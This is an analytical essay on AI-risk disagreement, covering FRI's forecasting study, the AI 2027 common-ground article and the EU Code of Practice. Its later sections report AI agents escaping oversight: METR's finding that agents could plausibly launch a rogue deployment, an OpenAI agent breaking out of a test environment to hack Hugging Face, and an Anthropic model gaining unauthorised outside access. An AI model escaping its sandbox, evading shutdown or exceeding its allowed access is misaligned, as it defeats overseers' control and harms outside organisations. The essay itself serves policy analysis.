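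*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in which sceptics and people concerned about AI risk debated on a private forum. It defines an "existential catastrophe" as extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one of them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

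| | Median forecast before | Median forecast after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the small shift among the concerned participants. Six of the concerned lowered their forecasts, and three of those six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public awareness made a slowdown in AI research seem more likely. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

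Scientists who try the method on their own disputes seem to do somewhat better. In a survey of scholars, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. But scientific opponents can often run a study together, while FRI's participants had only arguments to go on, because most of the events they were forecasting could not be checked until 2030 at the earliest.

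### They understood each other and still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides had not really engaged with each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things further ahead, or they disagreed about more than AI.

To check the first, they asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants worried about fast progress, the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, and companies with reasons to hurry.

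The report's summary calls this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, while its conclusion calls it "strong" evidence. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and someone can list an argument correctly without having taken it seriously. Still, another round of explaining would probably not have brought the estimates of 0.12% and 20% much closer.

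### What a crux is worth

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. FRI then calculated the chance of catastrophe that their forecasts implied if the event did not happen.

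The value of information measures how much someone expects the answer to change their own forecast. In one of the report's examples, a concerned forecaster at 25% gives a crux a 20% chance of coming true. The forecast would fall to 6.2% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it did not. These two figures have to average out at the present forecast, and they do:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Most probably, then, this forecaster will end up slightly more worried, with a smaller chance of becoming much less worried. To put a single number on this, FRI used a standard measure of the distance between a new forecast p and an old one q:

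D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value of information is the average distance, weighted by how likely each answer is. With base-10 logarithms, the distance is 0.054 if the crux comes true and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the value is 0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.013. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux provides about 5% of the maximum value. The best question for a typical concerned participant also provided about 5%, while the best question for a typical sceptic provided nearly 10%.

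Among questions that would be answered by 2030, each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For sceptics, the question was whether superforecasters would raise their median forecast of AI risk to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their forecasts. The median sceptic would not have changed their own forecast at all if the researchers had done so.

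One of the least informative questions was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment. The median participant in both groups would have kept the same forecast either way. They may still have thought testing was useful, because a government might pass such a law after AI had turned out to be dangerous, and the bad news and the benefit of the law could cancel out. But the result suggests that adopting a popular safety standard may not settle the argument about risk.

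### Why the best shared crux closes so little

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer to a question. FRI measured the distance between their forecasts in each direction, added the two distances, and compared the total today with the average total afterwards. A positive value means they expect to converge.

The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. FRI illustrated this crux with two participants, under the aliases Yael and Blake.

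| | Chance that the crux comes true | Forecast now | If it comes true | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptical) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

FRI combined the pair's two estimates of the crux into a single 22.2% chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities. The gap between the pair would widen to 30.3 points if METR found them and narrow to 19.2 if it didn't, since that would reassure Yael a little. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. The pair expect to converge only because they think METR is more likely not to find the abilities.

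The number is so small partly because people can't expect their own forecasts to go up or down on average. If they did, they should change them now. So Yael and Blake can each expect the gap to close only if the other moves. Based on Yael's probabilities, Blake's forecast will rise on average from 0.200% to 0.204%. Based on Blake's, Yael's forecast will fall on average from 22.9% to 21.1%.

A really good crux needs two people who disagree about whether an event will happen but agree about what it would mean. In the report's example, two people put the risk from AI at 1% and 40%. Both would go to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and both would drop below 1% if it didn't, so almost all of their disagreement would be gone by then. METR's finding isn't this kind of crux for Yael and Blake, because it would hardly change Blake's estimate.

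Other sceptics would react more to the finding. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance. Someone at 0.1% can't expect a big change without being inconsistent, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% would account for their entire present forecast and leave no risk in the other 90% of cases.

Some answers would increase disagreement. Both sides thought the alignment researchers would probably not halve their estimates. If they did not, a concerned participant at 30% would rise to 33.8%, while a sceptic close to zero would not change. FRI expected this question to increase that pair's disagreement by about 10%.

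Even a dramatic event could leave the gap between the two groups almost unchanged. FRI asked whether, by 2030, AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The median probability was 10% in the concerned group and 20% among the sceptics. If AI succeeded, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, compared with about 24% otherwise. The median sceptic would put it at 0.12% rather than 0.10%.

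These figures are fragile, partly because each group had only 11 people. FRI also asked one question twice, about whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. The concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. People may not know how they would react to events like these. Concerned participants had also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet some lowered their forecasts within weeks because policymakers were paying attention.

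### The best shared crux in 2026

METR has moved closer to the kind of finding the participants imagined. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes its first Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people knowing.

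This doesn't settle the crux, because showing that agents could plausibly start a minimal deployment doesn't demonstrate that they can gather resources and survive attempts at shutdown. The crux also doesn't specify how hard anyone must try to shut the agents down, so judges might disagree about whether to count an agent that restarts itself on another rented server after an engineer deletes it. Still, as of 2026, with four years left, the median sceptic's 1% looks too low.

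### Different timetables and different starting points

The groups were much closer when asked about longer periods and a wider range of harms. FRI asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in people's wellbeing.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
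| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up to the last one because they are medians of separate answers.)

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's median of 88%. But the sceptics thought the remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and people's reluctance to change would hold AI back. Their median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

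The camps agree over a thousand years partly because the question covers a long period and a broad list of harms, which would bring many forecasts together. The agreement is also of limited use to a regulator who must decide about a model next month. Still, "sceptic" is a slightly misleading label, since several of the sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high.

The last of the four explanations goes beyond AI. Sceptics tended to begin from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned began from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. One concerned participant attributed the difference to which outcome each side treats as the default. To illustrate with invented numbers, the risk of extinction is about 3% if it requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, but about 41% if survival requires five things to go right, each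 with a 90% chance. Neither approach is obviously right, and no event before 2030 will show which to use.

### An article by two opposed groups

Two years later, another pair of rivals looked for common ground in writing. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI taking over AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month, argues that change will be gradual.

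That July, some of the authors attended a two-day workshop where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a text from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025 and lists 11 points of agreement.

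Five of the points are about what to expect. AI will be at least as important as the internet, for example, and "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well, will probably not arrive before 2029. The other six are closer to policy:

- Researchers have not solved alignment, so people should treat any AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
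- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures and face regular independent audits, with better protection for whistleblowers.
- Governments need their own experts to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The method guarantees agreement, because the authors could drop or soften any point that one of them disliked. The eleven points therefore don't show how much they agree overall. But the audit requirement is a real commitment, because it would cost companies money and would apply during training as well as at the end.

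The article also contains a good crux, which FRI had struggled to find. The two sides disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive within a decade but agree about much of what its arrival would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if it does arrive by then, and the others think it more likely than not will. The drawback is that the crux may take years to resolve, since the three *AI 2027* contributors' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

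### The article's predictions after a year

The prediction about benchmarks is on track. The authors thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all the existing tests by 2027 or 2028. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set of METR's tasks, and its researchers would have to design longer ones.

The authors shared another prediction, that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. It has already failed, at least for mathematics, where AI had solved several famous open problems by the end of 2026. They also expected that, before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that could not operate autonomously for long. METR's finding about rogue deployments makes that doubtful too. Two opposed groups can agree on a forecast and both be wrong, so a regulator shouldn't treat their agreement as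 a substitute for evidence.

It is too early to judge the prediction that AI might still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have kept changing. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* timeline, reported that during 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for a superhuman AI programmer. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they published a major update because METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete, was doubling every four months.

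The two sides said they were working on measurements to distinguish between the two futures they describe. The obvious thing to measure is how well AI can do AI research, which *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined in two case studies. Narayanan and several staff of the UK's AI Security Institute co-wrote the paper, but nobody from *AI 2027* did. FRI's results suggest that this absence matters, because people who distrust a group of experts may not change their minds when that group reports something new.

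### Why there is no obvious middle

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how strong AGI could come about, and their different timelines follow from that, so choosing a date in between, say 2050, wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They regard strong AGI as a property of an AI system together with its surroundings. They think a laboratory can't build it alone, because the system has to learn from use in the real world, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research.

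Averaging the two theories' forecasts to get a date such as 2050 would hide their disagreement, as averaging can in a Delphi study. Neither theory predicts that date. A government that planned for 2050 would be decades late if *AI 2027* is right, and might impose emergency rules on an ordinary industry if it is wrong.

The article says little about what to do when the two theories lead to different recommendations. It sets no threshold and doesn't say what should follow if an auditor finds a model unsafe. It opposes a secret explosion in AI capabilities but doesn't say whether governments should stop one that a company announces. It also takes no position on pausing development. On alignment, the two sides agree about today's systems but disagree about more advanced ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other controls will help to manage AI, while their co-authors expect those controls to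 fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

### A declaration from left and right

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026 with the stated aim of keeping humans in charge of AI, has a broader range of supporters. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

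Groups from two factions that often argue about priorities have signed the same text. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI campaign about catastrophic risk, while the Center for AI and Digital Policy is a rights group.

However, the list of about 40 endorsing organisations doesn't show how many unions or churches read the declaration and declined. It includes no frontier developer, so it isn't evidence that campaigners agree with the companies that would have to follow the rules. Endorsers also don't have to state how likely they think a catastrophe is. A teachers' union may be thinking of classrooms and Pause AI of extinction, which makes the declaration another incompletely theorized agreement.

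### Sharing a policy without sharing a forecast

This suggests that rival camps could agree on safety standards without changing their forecasts. One of FRI's sceptics said that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same response, because both were far too high. Simple arithmetic shows when different forecasts justify the same response.

Suppose a measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, and everyone values avoiding a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, roughly ten years of the world's output. These figures are invented, but the forecasts are the final medians from FRI's study.

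| | Sceptic | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| Reduction in risk | 0.012 points | 2 points |
| Most the measure is worth | $120 billion | $20 trillion |

Both should support outside audits that cost $10 billion, but only the concerned person should support a long pause that costs $1 trillion. The camps can therefore agree on cheap policies even if their forecasts differ, but the difference matters once a policy becomes expensive. The measures in the joint article are mostly cheap by this standard, which may be why its authors could agree on them.

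The calculation assumes that both people agree on how well the measure works and care equally about the outcome, which may not be true. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and morals. Two people with the same forecast could still differ about how much the present generation should give up to protect later ones, and none of FRI's cruxes would reveal that difference.

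People whose estimates of AI risk differ enormously can still agree on whether AI exceeds a standard's risk threshold, provided that the threshold doesn't fall between their estimates. If the standard allows a risk of no more than 0.01%, someone who estimates 0.12% and someone who estimates 20% will both say that AI exceeds it. If it allows 1%, they will disagree.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether to ask people for a single probability. In its example, one side of a six-sided die definitely has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Giving a single number hides this uncertainty. Two camps might accept the same range even if they would never agree on a number within it. They would still have to decide which end of the range a standard should use, which is a large part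 of their disagreement.

Leaving forecasts unstated also has a drawback. Ezra Karger, one of the leaders of FRI's project, argued in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people in policy debates rely on forecasts anyway but rarely state them. An official may know that a company and a campaigner both support audits without knowing whether the company would still support them at ten times the price.

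Different forecasts help rival camps reach conditional agreements. Suppose a standard requires $100 billion of extra safeguards only if METR finds the abilities described in FRI's crux. The median sceptic gave that a 1% chance, so they would expect the standard to cost $1 billion. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, so they would value a promise that puts safeguards in place when they are most likely to be needed.

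Such a promise is harder to keep than to make, because once the evidence appears, the sceptic's expected cost of $1 billion becomes a bill for $100 billion. If the condition is unclear, the sceptic can refuse to pay by arguing that it hasn't been met. METR's finding of a plausible, minimal rogue deployment would already have started that argument. The parties would need to agree beforehand on the exact test and on who decides whether a model has met it.

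## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice under which AI developers must say, before they release a model, how they will measure its risks and when they will accept them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code after more than nine months of consultation with companies, researchers, campaigners and governments. Companies that sign it agree to have such criteria, but each company sets its own.

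The Code is a guide to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models with many uses, such as those behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. Two of the Code's three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, Safety and Security, applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model above its compute threshold has systemic risk.

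### Thirteen authors and a thousand commenters

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, chose the thirteen as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It wanted people with expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, who has also written about the dispute over compute thresholds, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

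Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The number of participants later grew to about 1,400. They could comment on each draft but not edit it. The chairs received 427 submissions before they started writing, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

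Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, according to a repost of the Commission's notice, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The chairs then read the 354 submissions and published a second draft in only three weeks. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues warned that if a passage had not changed, they might not have got to it yet.

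The working groups also met online to discuss the drafts. Selected participants spoke, while the rest could question the chairs and answer polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs held separate workshops with providers, the Act's word for companies that put models on the market. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

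The chairs decided the wording, and nobody outside their group of thirteen had a vote on it. The AI Office and representatives of the member states then judged whether the text was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign. In a US negotiated rulemaking, by contrast, any member of the committee can normally block the draft. The Code also isn't a standard in ISO's sense, since ISO requires consensus. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert and colleagues called the Code a possible "bridge" until Europe adopts a harmonised standard.

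The chairs finished on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May and three weeks before its obligations for general-purpose models began to apply. If they had not finished by then, the Act would have allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, so companies could not escape regulation by letting the talks fail.

### From a common scale to each company's own

The longest-running safety question was how to define "risk tiers" and who should decide which tier is too dangerous. A tier is a level of danger for one type of risk, such as cyberattacks. In other standards, the point where a tier begins is called a threshold.

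The first draft asked companies to match their safeguards to "tiers of severity", according to summaries by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert and the legal news service Mondaq (2024). The draft left out much of the detail. For example, the chairs asked participants which cybersecurity standards should apply at each tier.

The second draft came closest to a shared limit. Each company had to define, for every systemic risk it identified, a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, companies were to place these tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". They would also follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on the unacceptable level. By issuing such guidance, the Office, a regulator, would have set one limit for every company that signed.

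The chairs dropped the common scale from the third draft, explaining that it contradicted the freedom they had given companies to define tiers in different ways. For example, one company's cyber tier might begin when its model can break into a well-defended network without help, while another's might begin at expected losses of €1 billion a year. To tell which is stricter, someone would have to estimate how much damage the first model would do. The chairs could have required every company to use the same unit, but at this stage they chose to keep the freedom instead.

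They partly reversed that choice in the final text. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers tiers in Commitment 4. The wording compared here comes from the Future of Life Institute's copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks need tiers | Every systemic risk the company identifies | Those on a required list | Every one it identifies, but some may have other criteria instead |
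| Unit | Capability, harm, scale of use or a mixture | Capability, tendency, harm, estimated risk or a mixture | Capability, with other measures as optional extras |
| Tier that must exist | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
| Same scale for all companies | Where possible | No | No |
| Outside guidance on tiers | From the AI Office, including on the unacceptable level | International best practice or the AI Office | None in Commitment 4 |

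Companies must now define every tier at least partly by a capability threshold, which makes the tiers easier for outsiders to compare than they would have been under the third draft. But companies no longer have to label any tier unacceptable, and must instead explain how they will use their tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They also need at least one tier above the model's present level, so a company whose model reaches the top tier must define a higher one.

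The AI Office could still issue guidance on the level because, under a general clause, companies should read the chapter in line with any guidance from the Office. The second draft would have made that role explicit.

### What companies must do under Commitment 4

Under the final text, a company goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks from its model.
2. It defines measurable tiers for each risk and explains why using them will keep the risk acceptable.
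3. It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
4. It compares the results with its tiers, allowing a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment.

The safety margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company sets a tier at a 50% success rate in a simulated cyberattack, and its past tests have underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points. With a margin of 15 points, it would treat any score of 35% or more as reaching the tier.

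The duty to hold a model back became clearer in the final text. In the third draft, the main commitment was only to use the comparison "to inform the decision" about whether to proceed, although a later measure required companies to reduce unacceptable risk or keep the model off the market. Under the final text, companies "will only proceed" with development, release or use if they find the risks acceptable.

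A company must also set out its criteria in advance by completing its safety framework, the document that contains the tiers, at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision and stating the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company that released a model despite exceeding its own limit would have to explain this to a regulator in writing.

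### Two companies, one model and two answers

Commitment 4 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies can follow its steps and reach different decisions about equally capable models. For example, both models might complete a simulated attack in 30% of runs. If the first company requires further safeguards above 10% and the second above 50%, then, ignoring the safety margin, only the second can release its model as it is.

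A company can also change its own limit. If a model scored 55%, Commitment 4 does not expressly forbid the second company from raising its limit to 70%. The company would have to record the change, explain it and give the AI Office the new framework within five business days of confirming it. These requirements make it harder to change a limit quietly, but whether they prevent a bad change depends on how the Office responds to the explanation.

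The case for this arrangement is that nobody yet knows how to choose the right limit, and the experts in the 2024 thresholds survey did not clearly favour any one method. A common limit set in 2025 could also have gone out of date quickly, as the Act's compute threshold has. If companies publish different criteria and defend them, regulators may learn which work best.

The case against letting companies set their own risk thresholds is that the company with the most to gain from a release decides how much risk other people should bear. The company must justify its thresholds to a regulator, but it doesn't need anyone else's consent. The Code's third draft noted that its measure on outside input required companies only to disclose whether they had any.

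Under a common limit, OpenAI would still have had to interpret its tests of Astra, but it would not have had to decide whether the remaining risk was tolerable.

### The numbers that survived

The chairs did manage to put some numbers into the drafts. In the third draft, a company had to report a serious incident within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

| What happened | Time limit |
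|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity incident, or theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| Grave physical harm to a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rights | 15 days |

The chairs reported broad agreement that incident reporting was important and that they should clarify the time limits. They could also adapt limits the Act already set for other AI systems. A reporting deadline is a small burden compared with a delayed release, and a company can promise to meet it without first agreeing with others on how likely a catastrophe is.

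For security against theft, the third draft required every company to meet at least level 3 on a RAND scale, which the draft associated with stopping well-resourced non-state attackers. In the final text, each company defines its own security goal, and the commitment no longer names a RAND level. The goal must still cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and an appendix lists safeguards. The chairs therefore kept part of the common minimum while giving companies more say over how to describe and meet it.

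### How discrimination became optional

A separate dispute concerned which risks every company must assess. The second draft listed five: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. It put privacy violations, surveillance and sexual images made without consent on another list, which companies had to consider when looking for further risks.

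The third draft moved discrimination from the required list of risks to the second list, and weakened the duty to consider that second list. A company had to select a risk from it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable to the company and specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. This was another setback for rights campaigners, who had already failed to get privacy onto the required list.

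The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had taken part in three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the requirements had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It also objected to how little information providers would have to disclose. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said the Code should reflect the interests of people subject to AI products as well as those who use them. She compared general-purpose models to car engines, which governments regulate directly for safety instead of relying on checks on each type of car.

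The engine comparison suggests a good argument for keeping discrimination on the required list. If thousands of recruitment and lending products use one model, a bias in the model can reach all of them, and the companies that build the products may not be able to remove it. This reason had appeared in the second draft. The Act's definition of systemic risk also names fundamental rights.

But under the same definition, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. Software much weaker than a frontier model can reject tenants unfairly. On a strict reading, discrimination is therefore a serious harm but not a systemic risk, and is better handled by other parts of the Act that cover AI in recruitment and credit. On a looser reading, the scale of the harm is specific to frontier models because their capabilities lead so many companies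 to build on them. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret the law, so more evidence of bias would not settle it.

The final text gave rights campaigners part of what they wanted. Every company must assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks, based on types that include risks to fundamental rights, then analyse them and decide which are systemic. If it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must define tiers for it or, if tiers are unsuitable, other criteria.

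Companies therefore have to look for risks to rights, but they can conclude that there are none. A company could follow the whole procedure and decide that bias in its model is no worse than in older software, and this chapter would then not require it to test for bias or set a limit on it. Catastrophic-risk researchers got a stronger result, because companies must assess the risk of cyberattacks even if they think it is irrelevant. Manipulation does concern rights to some extent, since the second draft's examples included election interference.

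### Workshops for some, emojis for others

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, alleged that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting. The companies could talk to the chairs in their own workshops, while many other participants could only react with emojis. Industry representatives, in contrast, complained that providers made up only about 4% of the participants, although the Code was mainly about what providers would have to do.

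Both complaints can be accurate. If 4% of 1,000 participants came from providers, those 40 people would easily have lost a vote. But nobody voted, so a group's size mattered less than its chances of persuading the chairs. In a two-hour meeting of 250 people, each person would have less than 30 seconds to speak. In a separate workshop of the same length, 40 people would have three minutes each, and probably more, since several would work for the same company.

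The chairs needed the workshops to learn what only providers know about their models and to find out whether companies could carry out the measures. The organisers promised to share the minutes with all participants. The chairs also met national governments and members of the European Parliament. In March 2025 they planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then two drafts had appeared and only one round of comments remained.

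The chairs describe the Code as a joint effort by hundreds of participants and say that participants' comments led to "substantial changes". Notes in the third draft support the claim about changes, and show that the chairs loosened some requirements and tightened others. They dropped a requirement to reassess models every six months and narrowed a duty to publish safety documents. They also extended how long companies must keep incident records from 12 to 36 months, and added protection for whistleblowers at companies too small for an existing EU law to cover.

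This is some evidence that companies didn't simply get their way. However, the notes usually attribute a request to "stakeholders" without saying which ones, so readers can't count how often each faction succeeded. The chairs reported how many submissions they received but not how many developers, researchers or campaigners supported a given measure. They could have asked each faction to rate the main measures in the third draft, which would have shown whether any had support across factions.

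Companies also had influence outside meetings because they could refuse to sign the Code, whereas a campaign group that disliked the text could only criticise it. The Commission needed the largest developers to sign for the Code to matter, and the chairs would have known this. In their statement on the final Safety and Security chapter, the chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

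To persuade companies to sign the Code, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told them it was "aligned with their needs" because AI stakeholders had helped to design it, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Critics of the workshops could have cited the same statement as evidence for their case.

### Who signed

By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

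The names of the signatories are more informative than the total. The chairs had assumed that the safety obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and many of the 26 signatories were small companies unlikely to train a model with systemic risk, so signing the safety chapter required little of them. The signatures of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are better evidence that frontier developers could accept Commitment 4. xAI's decision also suggests that at least one company found the safety chapter easier to accept than the copyright chapter.

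These companies may have accepted the Code more easily because they already did much of what it asked. Several had published their own safety frameworks before the drafting began. A signature therefore doesn't show that a company would have accepted a common limit, and the fact that their thresholds differed gives some reason to doubt that it would have.

Meta still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. A company that refuses to sign mainly loses what Virkkunen called a "clear, collaborative route to compliance". The code differs from a purely voluntary pledge, which a company can ignore without legal consequence.

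Companies that signed can avoid stricter versions later. According to the third draft, the AI Office may encourage updates, but signatories have to sign each one separately. The chairs recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If a review added a common limit, a company could presumably keep to the old text and argue that it still complied with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

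The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). With these powers, the Commission can challenge the reasons a company gives under Commitment 4 for calling a risk acceptable. A few such challenges could gradually produce a common limit on acceptable risk, which the Code lacks.

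It would take the AI Office a lot of expert work to check judgements like OpenAI's on Astra for several companies, each with different tiers. The chairs had wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act as a whole. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began.

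The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Code's first serious test concerns events inside AI laboratories. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and asked the companies for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

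Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies. Both companies had signed the Code, but this had neither prevented the incidents nor protected the companies from scrutiny.

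*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

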